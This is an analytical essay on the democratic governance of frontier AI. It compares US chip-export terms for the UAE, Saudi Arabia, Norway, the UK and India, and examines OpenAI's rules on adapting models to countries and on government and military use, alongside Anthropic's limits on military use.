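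Public processes take time, and some critics fear that democracies which use them will fall behind countries that don't. Ovadya and colleagues concede that these processes can be very slow but think better methods can speed them up. They add that democratic control of AI would demonstrate the values people hope to protect by winning the AI race, though that would matter little if the race were lost. A better reply is that many decisions can be made early. A panel could spend months setting the conditions for releasing a model before anyone has trained it, and the developer could then apply them in a day. This wouldn't help in an unforeseen emergency, when someone would have to act first and answer to the public later.

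The hardest practical question is which public should decide. Anthropic's experiment used American adults, although people elsewhere also use its models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes such a process as a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern. The group-aware score limits majority rule somewhat, but it protects only groups that the software can detect. A religious minority of 2%, spread across both opinion groups, would barely change the score of a statement it found intolerable. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, criticises a "homogenizing" idea of democracy that involves finding the majority's true values and pushing minorities to go along with them.

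Ovadya and colleagues can answer part of this by leaving most choices to individual users and reserving collective decisions for effects that nobody can avoid. A company could also run separate processes in separate countries, as Huang and colleagues suggest when they call for tests with diverse communities abroad. That would work better in Norway than in Saudi Arabia, where the members of a panel chosen by lot could represent the population but still be afraid to say what they think.

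## How chip and data-centre deals with democracies and autocracies compare

Officials and executives have negotiated most access deals without consulting the public, so the governance terms mainly reflect what the suppliers and their governments want. American suppliers usually give democracies easier terms than autocracies, as would be expected if "democratic AI" described the partners. But since July 2026 the United Arab Emirates, which V-Dem classes as a closed autocracy, has had the easiest access to American chips in the Gulf, and since November it has had easier access than Brazil. American officials cited war, trade and export enforcement to justify the UAE's new status.

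Deals with democracies and autocracies can be compared fairly on six points: export permission, site security, ownership and operation, investment in the United States, limits on use, and what the parties publish.

### How Washington sorts buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, BIS wanted places that accepted security measures to receive the best American models and the large chip clusters needed to train them. In practice, the rule sorted buyers mostly by country. Eighteen close partners, including Norway and the United Kingdom, could buy with few limits, while China and other states under a US arms embargo were shut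 out. Everyone else faced national caps. This middle group included India, Switzerland and Poland as well as the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

Freedom House rated all 18 favoured countries Free, so democracy looked like a requirement. It wasn't enough, because Switzerland is a democracy and didn't qualify. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for a Georgetown University research centre, found that allies outside the top group complained that nobody had told them whether politics, technical risk or intended use had kept them out.

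In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not repeal the text until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In the meantime BIS relied on older lists. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries that BIS had flagged over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, and to any company with a parent in China or another embargoed state, wherever it operated. Norway, Britain and India were not among the 40, so most buyers there needed no licence. The UAE was included because of missile technology, a criterion unrelated to whether a country holds elections.

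### Microsoft's bargain with G42

American distrust of G42, the UAE's leading AI company, led to the most detailed safeguards in any Gulf deal. American security officials had criticised the company's links to Chinese firms. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a board seat, the two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this is a binding contract between the companies, which both governments helped to shape.

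Nobody has released the text of Microsoft's agreement with G42, so Chavez pieced the terms together from public statements. G42 must comply with American export law and screen its customers to exclude Chinese ones. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks its promises, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts. Microsoft also considered a "vault-within-a-vault", which would separate the chips and model weights, physically and digitally, from the rest of the building. In September 2024 the US government approved chips for a facility that Microsoft runs in the UAE.

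The agreement appears to cover only the Microsoft-run systems inside G42's data centres. G42's projects with other suppliers seem to fall outside it.

*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, assesses G42's break with China. Its researchers visited the UAE in late 2024, and a G42 representative told them that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched some of the disposal. Another G42 representative admitted that much of the equipment had already lost value. Bloomberg had reported that G42's Chinese investments went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that Tahnoon also oversees. The paper notes that e&, a state-owned telecoms company, still worked with Huawei. In 2021 e& held 40% of Khazna, which develops Microsoft's AI data centres in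 the UAE.

The researchers toured one data centre, where staff said security matched normal American commercial standards. They found no evidence against this, but doubted that commercial standards in either country would hold against state-backed attackers once AI became more valuable.

CSIS also recalled that DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati firm, took part in covert hacking and surveillance of journalists and human rights activists. It dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. The safeguards Chavez describes keep American technology away from China, but they wouldn't prevent an Emirati agency from using lawfully supplied AI against an Emirati critic.

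### Stargate UAE and the 500,000 chips

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced an AI partnership and a campus planned to cover ten square miles and draw 5 gigawatts of power. Its centrepiece is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 would fund and build and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026.

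Stargate UAE was the first project of OpenAI for Countries, which the company described in *Introducing Stargate UAE* as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". OpenAI listed Emirati investment in its American data centres as part of the deal and promised to make ChatGPT available throughout the UAE. It did not mention courts, the press or surveillance there, or explain how a computing cluster under a state-backed company would advance democratic values in the country.

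A preliminary agreement between the governments reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. G42 would get 20% of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, a year's imports would need about 1 gigawatt, and the full campus would take around five years to fill. G42's yearly share of 100,000 chips would use about 200 megawatts, as much as the first stage of Stargate UAE.

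American companies would own four in five of the chips, but Chavez points out that the UAE would still control the buildings through G42, and that its sovereignty over them could override American influence. Amodei's worry about seized data centres applies here.

Chavez expected the licences for these chips to ban Chinese technology and staff, require logs and audits, and give American officials inspection rights. But Stargate UAE had no equivalent of Microsoft's contract with G42, and the terms were still under negotiation in October 2025.

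BIS began by approving far fewer chips. In November 2025 it approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, EnterpriseAM reported. For G42, that was about a third of its reported yearly share. The first deliveries followed in May 2026. Mondaq's legal advisory *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* describes the 2025 Gulf deals as having strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users. Outsiders cannot check the details, because American law keeps individual export licences confidential.

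### The July 2026 rule

Two months later BIS removed the licence requirement itself for the most important Emirati buyers. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, took effect on 10 July. It took the UAE off BIS's lists for chemical and biological weapons and for missile technology, and added it to Country Group A:5, which holds Washington's closest export-control partners. Advanced chips still require a licence unless the buyer belongs to the government or BIS has approved it by name.

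Approved buyers fall into these groups:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud business Core42, for chips only, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

In the rule, BIS also promises to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor in Anthropic. Anthropic is not on the list of approved companies.

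The rule sets no yearly limit for G42. The 500,000-chip agreement may still restrain the company, since BIS called the change consistent with the May 2025 framework, but the rule itself doesn't require exporters to count shipments towards the 20% share.

BIS expected the change to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, saving applicants $950 in total, but a single application can cover thousands of chips. BIS did not have to ask for public comment first because export rules are exempt from the usual notice requirements.

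**Security.** BIS set no standard for guarding a data centre, recording who uses it or admitting American inspectors. It relied on the UAE's own export controls and on an American export control officer stationed there, who works with local authorities against smuggling. Companies apply to BIS to join the approved list, and BIS considers their compliance record along with American security and foreign policy interests. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

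The protections reported in 2025 may survive in unpublished agreements. But licence conditions apply only to chips that need a licence, so G42's purchases under the new rule aren't subject to such conditions unless another agreement imposes them.

Approved buyers are still subject to some general export controls. They cannot use the chips for prohibited purposes, such as certain weapons work, or pass them to prohibited users. In November 2026 BIS added a worldwide control on data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other embargoed places. A supplier needs a licence above 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly equivalent to 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says that if a data centre refuses to provide the information needed to verify this, the supplier is presumed to have known that a licence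 was necessary. The UAE's approved buyers aren't exempt from this control.

Physical attacks had also become a security concern by then. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, strikes hit two Amazon data-centre facilities in the UAE. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the UAE had been a great partner against Iran but had not necessarily shown that it could keep a data centre secure.

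**Rights.** BIS set no human rights condition. It also now lets the UAE government and certain approved companies receive some goods restricted for "crime control" reasons, a category that includes police equipment, without an individual licence. Officials reviewing a licence application for such goods normally consider whether the buyer might use them to abuse human rights. Exporters that use the exemption skip that review, though they must meet the exemption's other terms.

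The most puzzling clause requires G42 and Core42 to apply to keep their status if they have not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. BIS didn't explain the phrase. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control experts said they had never seen such language. The clause could require incorporation in an American state, the sale of a majority stake, or a separate American-controlled board for sensitive parts of the business. G42 said it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all applicable requirements.

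### OpenAI's terms and the oil company

OpenAI adds its own conditions to what governments require. In its security paper for OpenAI for Countries, it promises to protect model weights with measures that become stronger as the models become more capable, including security built into the hardware. Nobody may access its models, systems or intellectual property without its direct approval. It also reviews each new model before deployment, and acknowledges that some advanced models may be too risky for certain sites.

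These terms let OpenAI withhold its best model from a partner's data centre, and they give it more control over operations than the July rule gives Washington. But OpenAI applies them according to security risk, so a well-guarded site in an autocracy could pass more easily than a poorly guarded one in a democracy. The terms mainly protect OpenAI's property, and they give no rights to residents who fear what their government will do with the model.

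In November 2026 the UAE expanded from building AI infrastructure to using it to run a national industry. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42 to use OpenAI Frontier, a platform that coordinates AI agents. Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel* describes the first two uses. One combines decades of data from wells and surface facilities to plan how to develop an oilfield, which ADNOC expects to do in hours instead of months. The other continuously forecasts supply, demand, prices and margins, so ADNOC can estimate what oil is worth before extracting it. ADNOC said its experts would still oversee consequential decisions.

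ADNOC is a state-owned company, so it falls outside the licence-free status that BIS gave government agencies. Its agreement with OpenAI largely avoids this problem because the processing will take place on infrastructure inside the UAE, with G42's support. OpenAI gains a large customer and ADNOC keeps its oil data in the country, but the parties didn't disclose the price, according to TNOnline's *Estatal de petróleo dos Emirados Árabes faz parceria com OpenAI*.

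Abu Dhabi bodies signed three other agreements with OpenAI that day. UA.News' *Adnoc to deploy OpenAI frontier AI under G42 deal* lists a project to put government rules into AI-readable form, an investment-analysis agreement with the state fund Mubadala, and a five-year plan to expand AI in government, business and education. In The Tribune's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42*, Altman praised a "shared commitment to safety, accessibility and responsible innovation". In the remarks the paper quoted, he no longer mentioned the democratic values of the 2025 announcement.

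### Saudi Arabia has a licence where the UAE has a status

Saudi Arabia began from nearly the same position. Its national AI company, Humain, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. In May 2025 Humain announced two large projects. In the first, Amazon's cloud division and Humain would jointly invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", where Amazon would run the cloud systems and Humain would build Saudi models. In the second, Nvidia would supply 18,000 chips for separate sites that Humain would own and operate.

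The Nvidia project gives the host country more control than any other Gulf deal in Chavez's comparison. Once the chips arrive, no American company runs the systems, so American officials have less chance of noticing misuse. Chavez found no published security agreement for either Saudi project, and no bilateral agreement like the UAE's.

Humain received the same 35,000-chip approval as G42 in November 2025, but its access still depends on a licence. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that officials can revoke a licence for a specific product or user. She suggested that defence ties and compliance help explain the difference. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2024, a status it shares only with India. BIS also has an officer in the UAE, and it isn't clear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. The UAE and Saudi Arabia differ less clearly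 in their ties with China, because Emirati funds still invest in China and Huawei runs a cloud service in Saudi Arabia.

### Norway, the United Kingdom and India

OpenAI announced projects in Norway, Britain and India under a different commercial arrangement. In Norway, the British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker planned to own equal shares of a site near Narvik that would have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, and OpenAI would buy computing power from it. In Britain, OpenAI said in September 2025 that it might use up to 8,000 chips through Nscale, and possibly 31,000 later. In India, it announced in February 2026 that it would be the first customer of a data-centre business run by Tata Consultancy Services, starting at 100 megawatts. These figures describe what was planned, not how many chips were delivered.

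The Norwegian plan involved as many chips as G42 would reportedly receive in a year. Yet BIS set no expiry date for Norwegian buyers and did not ask Aker to become a US company. The new control on renting computing power to Chinese companies applies in both Norway and the UAE, but the Norwegian site needs no special status.

Ownership also affects how easily a buyer can refuse its government. Aker, Nscale and Tata are private companies that can take a government to court, whereas the UAE's main buyer is chaired by the country's national security adviser. If his agency wanted access to the buyer's computers, the company would be much less likely to refuse than Aker would. American export officials could require audits to compensate for this, but the July rule doesn't require them.

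The British government published the memorandum it signed with OpenAI in July 2025, but it is not legally binding. Microsoft and G42 have kept their binding agreement private.

| Point | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Norway, UK and India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export permission | No licence for government agencies, eight US firms, or G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027; presumed approval for most others | Licence required; Humain's 2025 limit equals 35,000 GB300 chips | No licence for most buyers |
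| Site security | Microsoft's terms partly reported; Stargate UAE's conditions undisclosed; no standard in the July rule | Licence conditions undisclosed | No special standard in US chip rules; OpenAI's terms for its partner sites |
| Ownership and operation | G42 owns the buildings; US firms run Microsoft's systems and plan to run Stargate UAE's | Humain owns and runs the Nvidia sites; ownership of the Amazon site undisclosed | Private firms own the planned sites; OpenAI buys capacity |
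| Investment in the US | Money for Stargate, alongside a $1.4 trillion national pledge | $600 billion national pledge; any link to chips undisclosed | A general expectation in OpenAI's terms |
| Limits on use | Export controls on restricted users; contractual limits on surveillance undisclosed | Export controls on restricted users; contractual limits on surveillance undisclosed | Export controls on restricted users, plus national courts and privacy law |
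| What the parties publish | The July rule and announcements; Microsoft–G42 text and ADNOC price undisclosed | Announcements; licence text undisclosed | Announcements, and the text of Britain's memorandum |

### War support and the Trump family's business

American officials gave reasons beyond compliance for the UAE's new status. In the July rule, BIS wrote that the country had "played a key role" in the American operation against Iran, and it also cited Emirati investment in the United States. According to a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*, the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. After the war began, Emirati officials again asked the White House for better chip access and got a warmer reception than before. They pointed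 out that India's trade status had improved after it became a Major Defense Partner in 2016.

The Trump family also had business with the Emirati officials who wanted the chips. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported $263 million in income from the sale. MGX, which Tahnoon also heads, used World Liberty's digital dollar for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule.

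The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told a House committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's relatives or World Liberty executives. He called the decision "one of the most significant achievements of the administration".

The timing fits a reward for war support, because Emirati officials had lobbied since the Biden years and succeeded only after joining the war. It doesn't rule out a role for the business ties, which already existed when the administration first agreed to large chip sales in May 2025. No public evidence shows that the payment bought the decision. The sentence about MGX deserves the most scrutiny, because BIS promised favourable treatment to a named investment fund without giving a reason. A plausible innocent reason is that MGX helps to fund American AI companies.

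### Alliance and diversion, or democracy

One explanation for these differences is that Washington cares about whether chips will reach China and whether the buyer is a useful ally. Another is that it gives better terms to democracies. Norway and Britain are both democracies and old allies, so their deals fit either explanation.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE are a better test. V-Dem scores them almost equally low, so if democracy explained the terms, theirs should be nearly identical. Their terms were similar in 2025, when each country's AI champion received the same approval. The UAE then fought beside the United States and got a much better status without becoming politically freer, as the alliance explanation predicts.

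Democracy can't explain why an Emirati company starts with an advantage over a Brazilian one. Freedom House has long rated Brazil Free, but under the November 2026 rule it joined Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as countries whose buyers need a licence because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that BIS will judge applications partly by how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Most Emirati buyers without special status also need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve their applications.

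India supports the same conclusion on V-Dem's rating, though less strongly on Freedom House's. American officials have not tightened its chip access as its score has fallen, and it still has the defence status that Emirati officials used as a precedent.

Diversion risk also falls short as an explanation. If it were all that mattered, BIS would have had good reason to keep inspections and reporting requirements for G42, whose break with China CSIS doubted. Instead, BIS removed the licence that could impose them. In January 2026 it had also opened a path for sales of some advanced chips to China itself, under conditions published in the Federal Register. Sellers had to limit volumes to half of what they shipped to American users, and buyers had to screen remote customers. A ban on supplying rivals would not have allowed these sales, so commercial interests must also explain part of the policy.

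Supporters of the Gulf deals can still argue that the infrastructure might bring democratic values with it. Chavez acknowledged that the partners aren't democracies, but thought that transparency, accountability and security requirements could make the deals models for later ones. The argument depends on those requirements being written down and enforced. He recommended that the United States separate civilian uses from military ones and mass surveillance, and scrutinise countries without credible oversight more closely. He also thought a programme for approving data centres in advance, with audits and reporting, could become a standard tool. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule abolished that programme.

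Democracy may still matter indirectly. Chavez argues that governments with strong legal institutions are more predictable and more likely to comply, so their promises are safer to rely on. That gives American officials a practical reason to trust Norway even if they don't care how it is governed. But it doesn't make them insist on courts or a free press in the UAE, where they accepted military cooperation and a promise to stop leaks.

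The deadline for G42 will show what Washington wants in exchange. People familiar with the talks told the Journal that G42 planned to become majority American-owned. Park thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to hold on to the licence-free status than to restructure for it. An American majority could give American officials more influence over the company's customers, but G42's data centres would still be on Emirati land and subject to Emirati law.

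## What partner governments may change in a model and do with it

A government that obtains a frontier model usually wants it to speak the local language and follow local law, and may also want it to respect official opinion. It will also use the model, for example in classrooms or police stations. OpenAI has published rules on both adaptation and use. In February 2026 it explained how far it will adapt a model to a country, and in July it explained what it won't help governments do in national security and law enforcement.

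### How developers adapt a model

Developers call this adaptation localisation. They have three main tools, and each leaves different evidence behind.

In fine-tuning, the developer trains a finished model on more examples, such as conversations in Emirati Arabic, adjusting its weights slightly until its answers resemble them. OpenAI uses this method because training a new model for each country would cost too much, according to Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. These small adjustments can bring out a dialect that was already in the model's original training data, but they can also shift the opinions it expresses. A model fine-tuned on a thousand flattering descriptions of a ruler will tend to flatter him, and its users will have no way to see why.

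System instructions are written orders that the developer or customer places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. They might tell the model to follow the national curriculum or avoid jokes about the king. They are cheap and quick to change, and an inspector who obtains the text can read what the developer or customer ordered.

Filters are separate programs that check a question or draft answer and block whatever matches a rule. They suit legal restrictions best because the developer can record each blocked item and notify the user.

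None of these tools works every time. Models can answer the same question differently each time, and users find wordings that get around restrictions. Albergotti therefore expects governments to find chatbots harder to censor than social media, especially once people can run uncensored open models on their phones. He is probably right about chatbots the public uses, but a government's own version is easier to control because its users work for the state.

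### What OpenAI promised in February 2026

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) bases its localisation rules on the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The rules OpenAI calls red lines apply wherever its models are used, including under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI won't allow its models to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out targeted or large-scale exclusion, manipulation, and uses that undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. It promises to safeguard people's privacy when they use AI.

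OpenAI's red lines would clearly forbid a system for tracking down members of a religious minority. They are much less clear about a chatbot that declines to criticise the president. OpenAI did not say whether that counts as manipulation, and it would make the judgement itself.

OpenAI made more precise promises about products it offers directly to consumers, chiefly ChatGPT. Localisation of these products may change the language or tone, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". ChatGPT could address an older user formally or explain inflation with local prices, but it could not understate the death toll of a massacre or leave out the opposition's side of a dispute. People must also have easy access to safety-critical information. When the law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must state in each affected answer what type of information is missing and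 why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify any information that OpenAI has added. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

One important limit on these promises is local law. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) says localisation must not override the binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". If a law bans one side of an argument, OpenAI can therefore remove that side, which changes the balance of facts. The notice still helps, because readers who know that something is missing can look for it elsewhere. But the government decides how much is removed, and Emiratis, unlike Estonians, cannot vote out lawmakers who pass a bad speech law.

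The rules also vary by customer. OpenAI commits itself to the stricter ones only in its own consumer products, and merely "encourages" developers who build on its models to follow them. A version supplied to a ministry is subject to the red lines, but not clearly to the rule on substance or the duty to show notices. Before OpenAI published the rules, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations warned The Preamble that serving a government is not the same as serving its citizens, because human rights belong to people. The February rules address her concern fairly well for the public ChatGPT, but much less well for the versions that governments buy.

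### Estonia's school app and the UAE's government version

OpenAI's education programme offers very different governments models adapted to local educational priorities. Its first partners included Estonia, Greece and Slovakia, but also the UAE, Jordan and Kazakhstan, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI "Ülkeler İçin Eğitim Programı" Projesini Duyurdu*.

Estonia's version is an app called ITI, part of the national AI Leap programme. It runs on ChatGPT Edu, the edition for schools and universities. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the education ministry, Estonian university researchers and OpenAI adapted it, and that ITI has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools.

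The clearest change is in how ITI teaches. It usually answers a question with another question, so a pupil who asks about the chemical properties of metals doesn't simply get a list. When an Estonian journalist asked for the pseudonyms of the novelist Eduard Vilde, ITI replied with a question about why he needed them. The programme's head, Ivo Visak, admitted in ERR News' *AI Leap project lead* that pupils call this "really annoying", and promised to adjust it. In one survey, 182 respondents gave the app an average of 3.07 out of 5, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report by OpenAI. That the app frustrates its users this way is at least some evidence that educators shaped it, since a company seeking popularity would have let it answer directly.

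Estonia also set conditions. It had wanted a European supplier, but the French company Mistral didn't yet have a suitable product, an official told The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. OpenAI and Google had to sign agreements on data. TuttoTech's *Grazie a un accordo con OpenAI l’Estonia integra ChatGPT Edu nelle scuole* (2026) reports that pupils' data stay on European servers and that a separate, protected database holds the usage logs. OpenAI may not train its wider models on what pupils type, according to tportal's *Dok se drugi bave zabranama i ograničenjima AI-ja, Estonija kreće u suprotnom*. Even so, rules on children's data delayed the launch for pupils, because the government first had to change the law. The foundation behind AI Leap worked with parliament on amending the schools act, Eesti Elu reported.

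Much less is known about the Emirati version. On the day OpenAI published its localisation rules, Albergotti reported that the company was working with G42 on a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told him this version was for the government's use, and that the public would still get the global ChatGPT, adjusted to Emirati law. An anonymous source who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The parties were still settling the details. OpenAI's post that day mentioned the Estonian pilot and unnamed "other countries".

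It isn't clear whether anyone finished the tuned version. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes the November agreements without mentioning it. The article gives most detail on an administrative project to put government rules into AI-readable form. OpenAI's models check applications for permits and certificates against those rules, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decision and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. The models run on servers in the UAE. When OpenAI first offered that option, it covered only GPT-5.2, not the newer GPT-5.6 family, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*.

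### One question under each set of rules

Albergotti uses gay rights to show how the public ChatGPT might handle local law. In his example, a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. Suppose someone there asks whether gay couples should be allowed to marry.

| Where the person asks | What the rules allow | Which OpenAI rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Public ChatGPT, no such ban | A full answer with the main arguments, in the local language | Red lines and consumer promises |
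| Estonia's ITI | A question back to the pupil, then help in weighing the arguments | Red lines; consumer promises not clearly |
| Public ChatGPT, with the ban | A partial answer or none, with a notice | Red lines and consumer promises, subject to local law |
| The reported UAE government version | Possibly the state's position, with no notice | Red lines; any contract terms are unpublished |

With ITI, the teaching method makes evasion harder to spot. Estonia intended the app to ask pupils what they already know about a subject, such as marriage law. But if it did this for gay rights and answered tax questions directly, it would be avoiding gay rights. A teacher could check by asking it about both.

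Under the ban, OpenAI would first have to decide what counts as promotion, including whether ChatGPT could list the countries where gay couples can marry. OpenAI's rule concerns telling users what it has removed, but Albergotti's hypothetical notice tells them that their request breaks the law. A gay teenager could read that as an accusation, and the exchange might remain in their account history.

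The government version raises a different problem because the model's answer to an official can become policy. An official drafting guidance for schools might ask the same question, get the state's view presented as settled fact, and copy it into the guidance. That answer would break the consumer rule on substance if the rule applied. Under the red lines, OpenAI would have to decide whether the guidance amounted to manipulation or large-scale exclusion. But a request to search employees' messages for signs that they were gay, so that the ministry could dismiss them, would plainly cross the red line against persecution.

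### What OpenAI refuses to do for security agencies

If the police made that search, OpenAI's July principles would apply as well. They cover current and future work in national security and law enforcement, including OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The company wrote them after listening sessions with staff and with advice from David Kris, an outside national security expert.

OpenAI gives priority to governments that commit to using its technology lawfully, accountably and for their people's benefit. It expects to work with the United States and its allies, but being an ally isn't enough to qualify. For allies that it concedes may fall outside a "democracy-based framework", it weighs strategic alignment, how the country is governed, how well it protects rights, whether anyone oversees its agencies, and how risky the proposed use is. It sets no minimum for any of these and cites no index,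 so it could approve or reject the UAE without breaking its own rules. The cyber defence partners OpenAI named in July included Australia, Japan, Germany, Poland and Britain, but no Gulf states.

An eligible government still can't do whatever it likes. OpenAI lists three kinds of use that it refuses to support:

- mass domestic surveillance
- high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, without appropriate human judgement and accountability
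- uses that evade legal obligations, oversight or accountability

The rule on high-stakes decisions would bar a police force from letting a model decide on its own that somebody meets the legal standard for arrest. An officer could use the model to organise evidence and then make the decision, but OpenAI says the officer's judgement must be real and warns that busy reviewers may defer to the model.

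The rule on force is less strict. A person need not approve every action, provided that people make informed decisions about the kinds of target, the area and the time limits. OpenAI requires closer review of systems that help select targets, but it doesn't exclude them or offensive operations. An earlier OpenAI policy pointed to a ban on using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the July principles as barring the military from using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, but that flat ban comes from the company's Pentagon contract. The principles themselves seem to permit some autonomous systems within limits that people have set.

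OpenAI expects decisions about particular deals to create precedents, which it compares to the "case law" of a common-law system. This approach can handle requests nobody foresaw, and a record of past decisions makes it harder to favour particular customers. But courts in common-law countries normally publish their reasons, hear both sides and allow appeals. OpenAI says it will share its precedents "with the company", so far as law and security allow, and will communicate any changes to the principles. An Emirati dissident could neither read nor challenge a decision that affected her. Precedent can also loosen rules, because one exception makes the next easier to justify.

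### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic has publicly insisted that the American military not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After the Pentagon cut ties with it in February 2026, the company wrote that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Military Will Not Use Tech for Surveillance or Weaponry* (2026). Neither limit rules out using the models in war, and Claude reportedly played a part in American combat operations in Iran that same weekend.

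OpenAI's contract of 27 February has similar bans and adds one on high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. The companies differed more over what counts as surveillance. Anthropic would let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, according to reporting cited in Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. But Anthropic wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on bulk data that companies sell about Americans, such as locations and browsing histories. OpenAI accepted "all lawful use", and someone familiar with the contract said it allowed anything technically legal.

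Within days, OpenAI narrowed the gap by adding a clause to its Pentagon contract that prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies (The Decoder, *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*). The clause still covers only intentional surveillance of people with American ties.

This reflects a disagreement about what a company should do when the law permits something dangerous. OpenAI thinks governments that answer to their people and respect the rule of law should make such decisions. Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid some things that American law might allow. Amodei has argued that recording every public conversation would probably be constitutional, and that AI could use the recordings to infer citizens' loyalties.

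OpenAI has the better democratic argument in a country where voters can change the law, because Amodei is not an elected official. Its approach is much weaker in countries where the ruler can authorise surveillance by decree, since a rule against "unauthorized" surveillance means little there. The rule also covers "unconstrained" surveillance, which a decree wouldn't excuse, and some of OpenAI's other bans, such as the one on fabricating evidence, don't depend on local law. Those would protect people in the UAE better than any clause that relies on what is lawful there.

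### Who would notice a breach

The Pentagon contract shows how quickly people in a democracy can react. Employees questioned it in public, journalists criticized the wording, some ChatGPT users switched to Claude, and OpenAI changed the text within days. But the critics were reacting to a document, and misuse inside a classified system would be harder to discover. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it keeps control of its safety systems and has staff with security clearances in the loop. They might notice an abuse but couldn't freely tell the public.

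OpenAI has promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits to democratic oversight bodies. It also plans to help them test tools for examining the records behind AI-assisted decisions. OpenAI says only authorised officials will have access to the findings. That is reasonable for secret operations, but the public would depend on those officials to act on them.

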